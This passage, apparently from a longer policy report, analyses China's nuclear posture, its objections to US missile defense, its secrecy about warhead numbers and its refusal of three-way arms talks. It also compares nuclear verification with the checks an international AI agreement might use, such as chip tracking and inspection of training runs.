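The treaties' counting rules also did not fit Chinese practice. New START counted the warheads mounted on deployed missiles, plus one for each heavy bomber, but China has traditionally kept its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime. *China's Nuclear Doctrine* (Xia, 2016) describes three levels of readiness. At the lowest, missile units train and maintain their equipment. At the second, after the leadership receives a warning that an enemy may use nuclear weapons, the units move to firing positions or prepare to move. They stand ready with warheads and fuel only at the highest level, waiting for a launch order that must come from the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces.

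Under the New START rule, China could have declared almost no deployed warheads. It could have accepted the limit of 1,550 and doubled its arsenal while still complying, so its signature would have been worthless to the United States. The Chinese nuclear expert Wu (2019) acknowledged the problem and wrote that any three-way treaty would need a new counting rule.

The alternative is to count stored warheads too. That would require inspections at storage sites, which are hard to reconcile with a deterrent that depends on concealment. It would also cover the thousands of warheads that the United States and Russia hold in reserve, which no treaty between them has limited. Counting launchers would be easier, since satellites can photograph silos. But an empty silo looks much like a loaded one, and China has built some 320 new silos since 2020.

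Storing warheads also benefits other countries, because a warhead in a depot is hard to launch by accident or without authority. American advocates of arms control have long wanted Russia and the United States to lower the alert level of their own missiles. China had already done this with its missiles and received nothing in return, so it had one less concession to offer in negotiations.

China may be changing its practice of storing warheads apart from missiles. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, still believe that it stores nearly all its warheads this way. But some American officials have told them that Chinese submarines carry nuclear warheads on patrol, a claim they could not confirm. They doubt that Xi Jinping would normally hand warheads to the military while he is purging its leaders, including those of the missile force. Liang (2026), in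 *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*, reports that US intelligence alleges China has put missiles in a third of the silos at its new bases. If those missiles carry warheads, the old counting rule would work better for China than it used to.

### Why interceptors matter more than warhead totals

China could tolerate having far fewer warheads than the United States as long as some of them would get through. Fan wrote that China would be comfortable with inferior numbers, and with its own vulnerability, if it could be confident that its forces would survive. Missile defense threatens that confidence because an American first strike would destroy most of a small arsenal, and the United States would then need only a few interceptors to stop the rest. *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*, a Brookings paper by a Chinese technical expert, reports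 that missile defense alarms Chinese specialists more than any other American program.

An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that 10 percent of the Chinese warheads able to reach the United States survive a first strike. The United States has 44 interceptors and assigns four to each incoming warhead. Each interceptor hits half the time, independently of the others. A warhead then has a one in 16 chance (½ × ½ × ½ × ½) of escaping all four.

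| Illustration | 40 warheads | 400 warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Survive the first strike | 4 | 40 |
| Met by four interceptors each | 4 | 11 |
| Met by none | 0 | 29 |
| Arrive, on average | 0.25 | about 30 |

With 40 warheads, China could expect an average of 0.25 to arrive, and about a three-in-four chance that none would. With 400, the defense would face 40 warheads and run out of interceptors after 11, so the other 29 would meet no resistance. A tenfold increase in warheads would raise the average number that arrive more than a hundredfold.

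Cuts in American warheads would barely change the first column. If the United States halved a deployed force of 1,550, it would still have 19 warheads for each of China's 40, which is more than enough for a first strike. The same 44 interceptors would matter much less to Russia, because on these assumptions 155 of its 1,550 warheads would survive and about 145 would get past the interceptors.

If a treaty capped China at 400 warheads but did not limit missile defenses, the United States could build 160 interceptors, enough to assign four to each surviving warhead. That would reduce the average number of warheads getting through from about 30 to 2.5. With 320 interceptors, or eight for each surviving warhead, the average would be about 0.16, lower than when China had only 40 warheads. The treaty would allow this buildup but forbid China from responding with more warheads. By accepting such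 a cap, China would be trusting the United States not to build interceptors. The United States and the Soviet Union refused to trust each other in this way in 1972, when they limited offensive and defensive weapons together.

Real interceptors are less predictable than these. Decoys may fool them, and one design flaw could make them all miss at once. China can also raise the share of its warheads that survive, for example by putting more missiles on trucks and submarines. An American president would be reckless to attack with only a three-in-four chance of escaping retaliation, so a small Chinese force probably deters more than the averages suggest. Still, the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome* argues that no shield could reliably protect the entire United States but concedes that a partial defense could stop part of an attack and give China and Russia a reason to build more weapons.

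### Chinese reactions to Golden Dome

For years Washington told Beijing that its homeland missile defenses were not directed at China. That assurance became hard to maintain in May 2025, when President Trump announced plans for Golden Dome, a shield that would combine more ground-based interceptors with satellites and weapons in orbit. The Brookings essay cites the Chinese analyst Guo Xiaobing, who observed that the United States had never before publicly said its strategic missile defense was aimed at peer or near-peer competitors. Many Chinese experts took this to mean that the United States had openly abandoned strategic stability.

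Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said the United States was "obsessed with seeking absolute security for itself", CBS News reported. *Golden Dome for America*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, explains that "absolute security" is a standard Chinese phrase for safety pursued without regard to anyone else's. Mao also urged Washington to abandon Golden Dome, according to Xinhua's *China urges US to abandon 'Golden Dome' for global strategic stability* (2025).

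Beijing had already tied the issue to arms control in a joint statement with Russia on May 8. The two governments accused Washington of seeking a first-strike capability and said this created "hardly surmountable obstacles" to considering nuclear arms control (Liang 2025, *China, Russia Sharpen ‘Golden Dome’ Missile Defense Critique*). The statement expressed particular concern about American means of suppressing missiles before launch, according to a survey of Chinese responses by the US Air Force's Air University (2025). In the illustration above, such weapons would lower both the 10 percent survival rate and the number of warheads that get through.

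In a second joint statement, in May 2026, Russia and China complained that Golden Dome contradicted "the interconnectedness of strategic offensive and strategic defensive weapons", according to The Standard's *Russia and China scold the United States over Golden Dome plans* (2026). The ABM Treaty was based on the same reasoning, and its limit on American interceptors had benefited China too.

CSIS's *Does the Golden Dome Create Strategic Instability or an Opportunity* argues that Beijing would object to any strong defense of the American homeland, even one without weapons in space. China's record supports this, since it opposed both Ronald Reagan's missile shield in the 1980s and the much smaller American THAAD battery in South Korea. But a country with few warheads that would survive a first strike has reason to object even to modest defenses, so China's consistent opposition does not show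 that its worry is insincere.

China's own conduct weakens its case more. It has tested a weapon that travels partway around the Earth in orbit before descending, which CSIS says could violate the Outer Space Treaty if China ever used it. In December 2026, Novelly reported on a Chinese test of a satellite-based weapon (*China space weapons test puts spotlight on Trump's Golden Dome*, 2026). China is also developing missile defenses, which the white paper justifies as purely for self-defense and aimed at no country. Chinese experts refused to accept a very similar assurance from Washington. Zhao (2026), in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, thinks widening gaps in perception now shape the nuclear relationship more than deliberate strategy does, and missile defense seems a good example. Some American experts agree with Beijing about the effects of Golden Dome, including Lamb and Grego (2026) in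 *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous*.

### Doubts about the pledge

Unlike the number of missile silos, which satellites can count, a no-first-use pledge cannot be verified. Alberque argues that such a pledge can never be fully credible, because a leader facing defeat over Taiwan or the loss of his nuclear force could ignore it. He also thinks a mutual pledge would favor whichever side expected to win with conventional weapons. In a war over Taiwan that could well be China, which would then have less to fear from American intervention.

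Some of the doubts about the no-first-use pledge come from China. Xia reports that Chinese scholars have debated whether to attach conditions to it, such as treating a conventional missile attack on China's nuclear forces as a nuclear one. A professor who suggested this to planners found little enthusiasm in the military or the government. In 2010 the Pentagon asked whether the pledge covered a demonstration shot, a high-altitude burst or a strike on territory that China considers its own, but it found no sign that the leadership wanted to add exceptions. When a 2013 defense white paper omitted the pledge, several American experts suspected a change of policy. Fan replied that the paper dealt with how China employs its armed forces and was not meant to set out nuclear policy. A 2015 white paper restated the pledge in full.

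Xia quotes a better defense of the no-first-use pledge from Zhang, a researcher at Harvard. A country that intended to strike first would need a larger and more complex arsenal on higher alert, whereas China kept its force small, stored its warheads separately from its missiles and trained its missile units to absorb a nuclear attack before responding. Outsiders could observe at least part of this. Xia adds that China would lose the moral high ground if it broke the pledge, although that might not matter much in a war for the government's survival.

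Zhang made his argument before the recent buildup, and some of his evidence is now weaker. The force is larger, and according to the Pentagon, China has begun building the ability to launch on warning, which means firing after sensors detect an incoming attack but before it lands. Chinese officials can say that this keeps the no-first-use pledge, since the enemy would have fired first. But launching on warning would require keeping warheads on missiles in peacetime, and a false alarm could lead China to use nuclear weapons first. An American planner now has less reason to rely on China's word, though none of this proves that China plans to strike first.

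### What counts as the minimum

In 2016, when outside experts put China's arsenal at about 260 warheads, Fan thought a major change in nuclear policy was unlikely and that predictions of a race to parity misread China. The arsenal has since more than doubled, yet the 2025 white paper still describes it as "the minimum level required for national security". Alberque concludes that an expansion this large contradicts both minimum deterrence and no first use.

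Zhang replies that Chinese leaders defined the minimum as a reliable capacity to strike back at their main adversary, not as a fixed number of weapons, and that the adversary changed. In the 1980s it was the Soviet Union. Once China could hit Soviet cities, it stopped building weapons and producing material for them, although it had almost no ability to retaliate against the United States, then a partner of sorts. After 2011 Beijing came to see the United States as the main threat, and Zhang dates the decision on the size of the new force to the military reforms of 2015 and 2016. Luo (2021) argues in *A Looming Strategic Arms Race in the Asia-Pacific Region* that an unrestrained arms race between Washington and Moscow also changes how much China thinks it needs to retaliate. Fan himself had listed missile defense among the developments that might alter Chinese policy.

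This definition is coherent, and the illustration supports it, since 40 warheads were too few against 44 interceptors and 400 might reasonably count as a minimum. But nobody can know in advance how high this minimum will go, because it rises with every improvement in American defenses and Beijing alone decides when it has enough. Zhang concludes that the extent of the buildup will depend heavily on what Washington builds. That may be correct, but it also conveniently makes Washington responsible for Chinese decisions. Some Chinese strategists also want more than a minimum. Xia describes a school that favors "limited deterrence", and one of its writers called in 2004 for a more comprehensive deterrent because of American nuclear threats over Taiwan.

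Kristensen and colleagues find no evidence that China's buildup will produce an arsenal equal to the American one, so the critics overreach when they call it a drive for parity. The Pentagon's highest projection, which it no longer repeats, was 1,500 warheads in 2035. Even that would be less than half the current US stockpile.

A larger arsenal does give China more to bargain with. According to Rust, Wu expects the expansion to push Beijing toward a new approach to arms control, since the old imbalance was its reason for staying away. A possible sign of this came in November 2026, on the morning of a meeting with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, when Trump told Fox News that the Chinese had offered to stop building if the United States would cut 2,000 weapons. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports the remark and notes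 that the three leaders agreed on no limits. Trump's paraphrase in a television interview is weak evidence of a Chinese offer. He also mentioned only warheads, not the missile defenses that Chinese experts say worry them most.

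## Secrecy, inspection and the problem of verification

A limit on weapons is of little use unless someone can count them, and China has protected its nuclear weapons partly by making them hard to count. Washington and Moscow opened their missile bases to each other's inspectors because both thought it made them safer, but Chinese experts have argued that similar visits would make China less safe. Their argument depends on how a small nuclear force survives an attack, so it applies only partly to AI, where inspectors would learn different things.

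### Why an unknown number protects a small force

For years after China acquired long-range missiles in the 1980s, it had so few that a surprise attack might have destroyed them all. A Chinese technical expert writing for Brookings says China had to rely on "quantitative ambiguity". It did not disclose how many weapons it had, so an attacker could not be confident of hitting every one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States has located 20 Chinese missiles and can destroy all of them. If it knows that China has exactly 20, it need not fear retaliation. If it sees a 20 percent chance that China has hidden five more, a first strike carries a 20 percent risk of losing several American cities. That risk deters an attack even if the five missiles do not exist, as long as the United States cannot rule them out. Inspections confirming that China has only 20 missiles would therefore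 weaken its deterrent much more than a Chinese announcement of the total, which the United States might not believe.

Wu Riqiang explains in a 2016 chapter of *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking* that China could achieve only an uncertain ability to retaliate and therefore tried to keep its rivals guessing. The United States and the Soviet Union had such large arsenals that they could give each other the coordinates of their bases. Britain and France had few weapons but kept at least one quiet submarine at sea, so publishing their totals did not help an attacker find it. China had neither a large arsenal nor quiet submarines and did not usually keep its land-based missiles on alert.

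Wu thought China could safely reveal the rough size of its arsenal, which he put at no more than 300 weapons, and could even benefit from publicizing missile tests to remind others that it can retaliate. But exact totals and storage sites would help an enemy plan a disarming strike, and details of a missile's trajectory and guidance would help it design countermeasures.

Some Chinese secrecy has little to do with deterrence. Wu attributes part of it to habit and a closed political culture. China kept the address of its missile force's headquarters secret even after two American defense secretaries had visited. In 2014 an environmental monitoring center in Shaanxi province apparently revealed the existence of the DF-41 missile by accident, in a progress report on its website. Foreigners who see China hiding things for no good reason will find it hard to tell which secrets protect the deterrent.

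Secrecy also leads other countries to exaggerate the Chinese threat. Wu mentions a Georgetown University team's estimate of 3,000 Chinese nuclear weapons and a Russian estimate of 1,600 to 1,800, both several times his own figure. More recently, *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (Cheng 2026) reports that uncertainty has led some US officials to assume that China has abandoned no first use and wants parity with the United States. Cheng considers this possible but not necessarily the most likely outcome. American planners who expect the worst will want more weapons and interceptors, which particularly threaten a small force.

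### What inspectors would learn at a missile base

The inspections Washington and Moscow agreed on suited missiles in silos. Silos cannot move and satellites can photograph them, so inspecting one reveals little new about where to aim. China could not rely on silos in the same way while it had so few missiles. According to the Brookings author, as American detection improved, hiding the number of its missiles no longer protected China enough, and it developed missiles that could move on land or at sea.

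A missile on a truck survives because the attacker does not know its current location. Suppose the truck averages 40 kilometers an hour and a nuclear warhead destroys it if it explodes within 5 kilometers. Fifteen minutes after the attacker last knew its position, the truck could be anywhere within 10 kilometers, and covering that area would take about four warheads (10² ÷ 5²). After two hours the radius is 80 kilometers and the attacker needs about 256 (80² ÷ 5²). These figures are rough, since trucks need roads and the blast areas would overlap. An inspector's visit would reveal the truck's position, and the search area would start growing again from zero. Repeated visits would also show which shelters and roads the trucks use, and that information would stay useful for years.

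China's new silos are easy to find, but if only about a third of the 320 contain missiles, as US intelligence alleges, an attacker who does not know which ones must aim at all of them. Inspections could reduce the number of targets to about 107 by revealing which silos contain missiles.

According to Wu's chapter, the arms control scholar Li Bin expected the location of China's weapons to become more important to their survival than their number. If he is right, Beijing could eventually go beyond the upper limit Wu has urged it to disclose and publish an exact total, while still having good reason to keep inspectors away from its bases. Inspectors could instead count missiles as they left the factory, as Americans did in the Soviet Union, without learning where the missiles went. This would suit a force of several hundred warheads better than one of a few dozen, because a larger force depends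 less on keeping its total secret.

China does not object to all inspection. When talks on the nuclear test ban began in 1994, it disagreed sharply with the United States over on-site inspection and the use of national technical means, as Medeiros (2001) recounts. Wu says the two countries' positions later reversed. The US Senate attached restrictions to inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, while the Chinese government and Chinese companies welcomed inspectors.

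Wu's account may flatter China, but figures in the 2025 white paper from China's State Council Information Office support part of it. By the end of 2024 China had received 701 chemical weapons inspections, more than any other country, including 508 at civilian industrial sites. The white paper also endorses verification for the Biological Weapons Convention and for a proposed ban on producing nuclear material for weapons. However, these arrangements apply to many countries, and chemical plant inspections do not reveal where China keeps its missiles.

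### Intentions before capabilities

Chinese officials say their country is already open about what matters most. According to the State Council Information Office, "transparency in intentions and policies is of the most practical significance". It presents no first use as the most practical measure of transparency and says each country should decide voluntarily what else to disclose, which would rule out inspections on demand.

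The argument is that weapons are alarming only when their owner is hostile. Wu gives the example of the United States, which worries about North Korea's nuclear weapons but not about Britain's. If two governments first made their intentions clear, the number of weapons each one has would matter less. Many Chinese scholars add that strong countries should disclose more than weak ones, because the United States could publish the exact size of its arsenal without weakening its deterrent and China could not. Two of them, Xu Hui and Han Xiaofeng, suspect that the United States gains the most when a rival refuses to disclose, because it can then discredit the rival and justify containing it.

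Americans reply that nobody can inspect an intention, and that leaders can lie about their intentions or change them much faster than they can change an arsenal. The British example also counts against the Chinese argument, since Americans trust Britain because of decades of alliance, not because of anything it has declared about its nuclear weapons.

China and the United States can each wait indefinitely for the other to move first. In 2009 Major General Qian Lihua of the Chinese defense ministry said that military transparency depends on mutual trust, which American arms sales to Taiwan and surveillance off China's coast had damaged. Washington expects openness before it will trust China. Wu concedes that starting with trust doesn't work when trust is unattainable, but also warns that small practical steps may never produce it.

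Beijing has also been less open about its intentions than it claims. It says when it would use nuclear weapons but not how it decides the size of its arsenal, and Wu acknowledged in 2016 that its future plans "barely come up at all" in official disclosures. The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) found that the latest white paper said little about the reasons for the buildup. Chinese officials could explain those reasons much more fully without revealing where any missiles are.

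Rust (2025) offers a more sympathetic reading in *How Should We Read China’s First White Paper on Arms Control*, suggesting that an end to Chinese secrecy would not necessarily be good news, because it might mean that China was giving up its defensive posture. A country with thousands of warheads on alert can risk publishing the coordinates of its bases. This is a reason for China to be careful about what it reveals, but it does not explain why Beijing says so little about the purpose of its new weapons.

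### The laboratory exchanges and the Cox Report

Chinese experts say that their country was once remarkably open with the United States and got little in return. According to Wu's chapter, Americans visited almost every facility where China developed nuclear weapons in the 1980s and 1990s, as well as its test sites. Engelsberg Ideas' *Inside China's dangerous nuclear game* describes the trip of one of them, Danny Stillman, the head of intelligence at Los Alamos, the US nuclear weapons laboratory. He arrived in China in April 1990 and visited the weapons complex at Mianyang and the test site in Xinjiang.

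According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, five people visited the Lop Nur test site in June 1990. Three of them worked in intelligence, including Stillman and the head of intelligence at the US Department of Energy. Wu says that China knew intelligence officers were among its visitors and let them in because relations were good. China may also have let them in because the two countries had long shared an enemy in the Soviet Union, or because, as a small nuclear power, it wanted a stronger one to see that its weapons worked.

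According to the Brookings essay, the United States had indicated that it would receive Chinese scientists at its Nevada test site but later refused. Chinese organizers have worried ever since that Washington would block reciprocal visits. The essay doesn't give the American reason for the refusal, though protecting weapons secrets would be an obvious one.

Cooperation nevertheless became more formal. *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998) traces the program to a request that Robert Einhorn, a State Department official, made to the Department of Energy in July 1994. Nuclear weapons laboratories from both countries took part, and one of their subjects was how to verify arms control treaties. The program might therefore have produced inspection methods that both sides could accept.

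The exchanges stopped after a select committee of the US House of Representatives accused China, in the 1999 Cox Report, of stealing designs for American thermonuclear warheads. Beijing called the accusation groundless, and Chinese scholars were outraged. Chinese nuclear scientists also found it harder to get American visas.

Some Americans with direct knowledge of the weapons program did believe that spying had helped China. *The Chinese nuclear tests, 1964–1996* (Reed, 2008) lists "intelligence gathering" among the reasons for China's rapid early progress, along with intellectual rigor, technical sophistication and hard work. Reed, a former weapons designer and secretary of the Air Force, describes five Chinese visitors to a 1989 physics conference in Albuquerque who seemed to be "jolly academic tourists" but turned out to be leading scientists from China's nuclear weapons laboratory. Their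 host was Stillman, so American intelligence was interested in them too.

The American laboratories rejected the committee's account of the exchanges. *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program*, a paper in the Energy Department's archive, says that elaborate controls protected American secrets from the start and calls the suspension a setback for arms control. In a history for the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, goes further and rejects the common American belief that China's program succeeded mainly through imitation and theft.

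People who took part in the exchanges had an interest in defending them, but they also knew what their visitors had seen. The best-known prosecution of the period, the FBI's espionage case against the Los Alamos physicist Wen Ho Lee, did not support the committee either. It had collapsed by 2000, according to Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014). China may still have stolen secrets, but the United States ended the exchanges without showing publicly that they had been the source of a leak.

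Scientists tried to revive the program under George W. Bush and Barack Obama. According to the Brookings account, they failed because the American side would not acknowledge that the earlier exchanges had been "mutually beneficial". Yet the Federation of American Scientists writes that Stillman learned more about China's nuclear weapons facilities than any other American, and that the CIA objected to about 15 percent of his book on the subject. The Chinese complaint therefore seems fair as far as access is concerned, whatever Chinese intelligence was doing elsewhere.

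### What inspectors would examine in AI

An agreement limiting AI would require inspectors to look at chips, data centers, training runs or test results. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) are technical studies that describe the options in detail. Some of these checks would reveal much more than others.

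| Object | Possible checks | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Registers, spot counts, cameras, chips that report their location | Total computing power, and so the scale of training a country can manage |
| Data centers | Visits, measurements of power use, satellite images | The size and position of sites, some of which also run classified systems |
| Training runs | Activity logs, sensors, repeating part of the work | How much computing a model needed and, if safeguards fail, its code and data |
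| Test results | Running agreed tests on a protected copy of the model | What the model can do and where it fails |

Chips are the closest equivalent to warheads, because inspectors can count them. At the rate assumed in the draft superintelligence treaty, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips perform 10²² operations in about a week, so 16,000 would perform 10²⁵ in the same time. A rival could therefore use a chip count to estimate roughly how large a model the inspected country could train, and how far behind it was.

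Inspectors might not have to visit every chip. A chip could answer signals from servers at known locations, and the delay would show the maximum distance between them. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within a thousandth of a second means the chip is within 150 kilometers of the server. This method would reveal only the chip's general location, and anyone who extracted its secret digital key could make another device answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that sufficiently secure chips were at least two years away.

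Hidden chips are a harder problem. A country could split a training run that needs 100,000 chips among 20 sites with 5,000 each. According to Scher and Thiergart, each site would use about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, which is too little to stand out. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer tracking chips from the factories that make them, of which there are fewer than 20, to searching for secret buildings. If some chips went missing, inspectors would want access to many modest sites, including military ones.

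Training runs are the most sensitive thing to inspect. Inspectors could repeat part of a declared run in a data center that both governments trusted and compare the results, but the developer would have to bring its code and data there. A less intrusive method would restrict the connections between groups of, for example, 128 chips. Each group could still send answers to users, but could not exchange with other groups the much larger volumes of data that training requires. Inspectors would check the cables and equipment without seeing any code.

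Baker and colleagues describe six kinds of checks that could back one another up. The three technical ones are security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure such things as power use. They warn that many of these technologies have yet to be built or tested against serious attempts to cheat. Features inside chips also require trust in the supplier, which for China might well be an American company. Beijing would probably find it easier to accept devices that are attached from outside and that both governments have examined.

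The other three kinds of checks are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and the work of national intelligence agencies. They need the least new technology but would be awkward for China. China already complains of foreign cyber espionage in its white paper and would be unlikely to welcome an agreement that relied on more of it. Whistleblowers would also be more useful against the United States, where employees can more easily speak to journalists and Congress.

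### Why sharing safety data looks risky

Distrust may make it hard to share even safety information, which might seem easier than admitting inspectors. The Economist's *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* (2026) reports that some people in China suspect American laboratories of using safety concerns to control the development of AI, and that some see requests for safety data as a ruse to obtain Chinese technology. The article does not name them, so it is hard to tell how common these fears are. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment tells the magazine that Chinese strategists are generally skeptical of agreements with a technologically superior counterpart.

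The fear has some technical basis. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, points out in the same article that data used to monitor safety is hard to distinguish from information that matters for development. For example, a record of how a laboratory taught its model to refuse dangerous requests could also help a competitor train a better model. A detailed list of failures would show which problems the laboratory had not yet solved.

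But most Chinese models are open: their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Foreigners can download and test these models without permission, as US government researchers did with DeepSeek's. Sharing test results for a published model would therefore reveal little. The risk of revealing secrets is greater for unreleased models, training data and records of failed experiments.

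As a compromise, both countries could adopt the same tests and keep the results to themselves. This would protect their secrets, but neither could know whether the other had run the tests honestly. They could instead run the tests in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip that accepts only code both sides have approved and shows neither side the other's secrets. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand a determined attack by a powerful state.

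Even a perfectly secure test might not show whether an AI system is safe. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, note that inspectors under the INF Treaty could measure neutrons to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. AI has no comparable measurement that experts would accept as proof of safety. Inspectors might confirm that a country had kept to a limit on training and still not know whether its model was dangerous.

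Disclosure also does different kinds of damage with nuclear weapons and AI. Knowing the location of a mobile missile helps an attacker for a few hours, but does not teach anyone to build the missile. A stolen AI model can be copied any number of times, and its owner cannot make it secret again. But China has no retaliatory force in AI that would stop deterring a rival who learned exactly how many chips it has. Secrecy about location could still be useful. Fujimoto and Benz discuss a proposal under which states would sabotage any rival that tried to dominate AI, and a list of data centers would help the saboteurs.

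### When inspection would favor China

Inspection of nuclear weapons hurts the weaker side more, because an enemy could use what inspectors found to destroy a small force but not a large one. In AI, the stronger side may have more to lose, since it has more that is worth stealing. It also has more for inspectors to check. If the United States had 80 percent of the world's AI chips and inspectors sampled chips at random, they would check four American chips for every one elsewhere.

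The 80 percent figure comes from a hypothetical scenario by Scher and Thiergart, which they consider plausible but not their main forecast. In it, an American company working with the US government develops a system in early 2026 that can do almost all remote work. China fears that the Americans will use it to build far more capable systems, and threatens war. To avoid war, the two governments agree to let China verify that American development is moving slowly. Monitoring falls mostly on the United States because China has few chips. China might also get access to the previous generation of American models or a share of the economic gains.

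The date has passed without such an agreement, but the story shows when inspection could favor Beijing. China would have to be behind and more worried about American progress than about delays to its own. The checks would also have to cover the largest computing sites without exposing Chinese code. Chinese strategists fear nearly the opposite agreement, in which a leading country inspects a weaker one and keeps its lead.

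Washington would have little reason to sign an agreement while it was comfortably ahead. Scher and Thiergart say that the United States might not need international cooperation if chip restrictions and strong security preserved its lead, because it could then control the most advanced AI through domestic regulation. In their story, the United States changes its mind only when threatened with a war that could turn nuclear. Washington might be more willing to sign if China's AI also frightened it, but American inspectors would then want to see more of China.

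Some Americans would reject any AI agreement with China. NIPP expects China to cheat on one and compares the danger to Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles. The risk of cheating is as much a reason for strict inspection as for having no agreement. But strict inspection would bring Chinese experts into American data centers, and Congress reacted badly in 1999 to much more limited contacts between the two countries' laboratories.

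## China's refusal of three-way nuclear talks and the growth of its arsenal

In April 2019 President Trump told his officials to seek a nuclear agreement that would include China as well as Russia. On May 6 Geng Shuang, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, said China would not take part in any trilateral negotiation on nuclear disarmament. Chinese officials have given much the same answer since, on the grounds that China's arsenal is far smaller than those of the United States and Russia, though it has roughly doubled since 2019.

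### Seven years of invitations

In a defense white paper that July, the Chinese government warned of "growing signs of arms races". It did not name Trump, but the Federation of American Scientists, in *New White Paper Subtly Criticizes Trump’s Approach to Arms Control* (2019), thought several passages were aimed at him.

American pressure grew in 2020 under Trump's new arms control envoy, Marshall Billingslea, who insisted that any successor to New START include China. When he met Russian negotiators in Vienna in June, his staff put Chinese flags in front of empty chairs, and he posted a photograph of them online. Fu Cong of the Chinese foreign ministry said in July that China would happily join the talks the next day if the United States cut its arsenal to China's level, but that he knew this would not happen. By August Billingslea was asking only for a framework that China could join later.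 Joe Biden extended New START for five years in February 2021 without China.

Billingslea had little to threaten China with. China had no treaty to lose, and ending New START would have removed limits on Russia's much larger force as well as America's. His campaign coincided with a debate in China about building more weapons. In *Managing the Sino-American Dispute Over Missile Defense*, Zhao (2020) called the openness of this debate unprecedented. Supporters of expansion believed that only a larger arsenal could prevent a war with the United States. One supporter, Hu Xijin, then editor of the nationalist newspaper *Global Times*, called in May 2020 for 1,000 warheads.

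The Biden administration discussed nuclear arms control with China alone in November 2023, but the two countries have not held another such meeting since. In July 2024 the Chinese foreign ministry suspended the talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan. In *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*, published the same month, Zhao (2024) wrote that Chinese officials were saying the two countries should stabilize their political relationship before taking on nuclear issues. Beijing gave up little by suspending the talks, since Washington wanted them more. China still notified the United States and France before test-firing an intercontinental missile that September, according to Kristensen and colleagues.

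Beijing restated its position in November 2025 in its first white paper on arms control in 20 years. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre notes in *The Chinese white paper on arms control in the "new era"* that this was also China's first statement of nuclear policy since the rapid growth of its arsenal became public. The government again promised to keep its arsenal to a minimum and stay out of arms races, but it has never defined what counts as a minimum or an arms race, and it has barely acknowledged its three new fields of missile silos. In the white paper, China's State Council Information Office gave a whole chapter to "leading" international security governance in "emerging fields", so Beijing evidently finds it easier to propose rules for new technologies than to discuss how many warheads it has.

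### New START lapses and three presidents meet

New START expired in February 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Trump did not try to negotiate a successor and turned down Vladimir Putin's offer to keep observing the treaty's main limits. Secretary of State Marco Rubio instead called for a "new era" of arms control that included China. The United States let the limits on Russia's larger arsenal lapse while it sought limits on China's smaller one, and by December it had no limits on either arsenal.

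Also in February 2026, US Undersecretary of State Thomas DiNanno accused China of having secretly conducted a nuclear test on June 22, 2020, and of preparing for others with yields in the hundreds of tons. China called the accusation completely groundless. The organization that monitors the nuclear test ban confirmed that its sensors had detected two small seismic events near China's Lop Nur test site that day, but said they were too weak for it to judge the cause with confidence. Norwegian seismologists could not rule out a small earthquake. Satellite images show new tunnels and buildings at Lop Nur that would be useful for future tests, but they do not prove that China conducted one in 2020. The United States has published no further evidence. The Arms Control Association reports that Chinese and American officials have since discussed the matter quietly at international meetings.

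In October Trump said he was consulting China and Russia about "denuclearization". Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning replied on October 16 that China's nuclear forces were nowhere near the scale of those of the United States and Russia. She said that asking China to join disarmament talks at this stage was unfair, unreasonable and impossible, according to *特朗普称正与中俄磋商无核化问题，中国外交部回应* (2026), a report by the Chinese service of Sputnik, a Russian state news agency.

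On the same day, China's disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, told a UN committee that "the state with the largest nuclear arsenal" should make drastic cuts, according to Xinhua's *China calls for joint efforts to address risks, challenges in nuclear field* (2026). He meant the United States, since he went on to quote its stated aim of having the world's "most robust, credible and modern nuclear deterrent". By most outside estimates, though, Russia has more warheads. Beijing used to address such demands to both superpowers, but now seems inclined to exempt Russia, its partner.

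Five weeks later, Xi Jinping hosted Trump and Putin in Shenzhen for the first summit of the three countries. Their declaration, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points, and nuclear weapons come last, after oil products and the International Criminal Court. The presidents reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. They also promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing proliferation, but set no date and didn't mention limits.

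In the remarks Xinhua released before the meeting, Xi called for the eventual destruction of all nuclear weapons but did not repeat China's demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it would negotiate. The omission may be a concession or a host's politeness. Mao had stated the refusal plainly only a month earlier, and no Chinese official has withdrawn it.

### How many warheads China has

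Chinese officials base their refusal on a comparison of arsenals, but China has never published the size of its own. The most widely used estimates come from the Pentagon's annual report on the Chinese military and from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The SIPRI figures in the table are for January of each year. The figures for the United States and Russia also come from SIPRI and exclude retired warheads.

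| Year | China (Pentagon) | China (SIPRI) | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Low 200s | 320 | 3,800 | 4,315 |
| 2024 | More than 600 | 500 | 3,708 | 4,380 |
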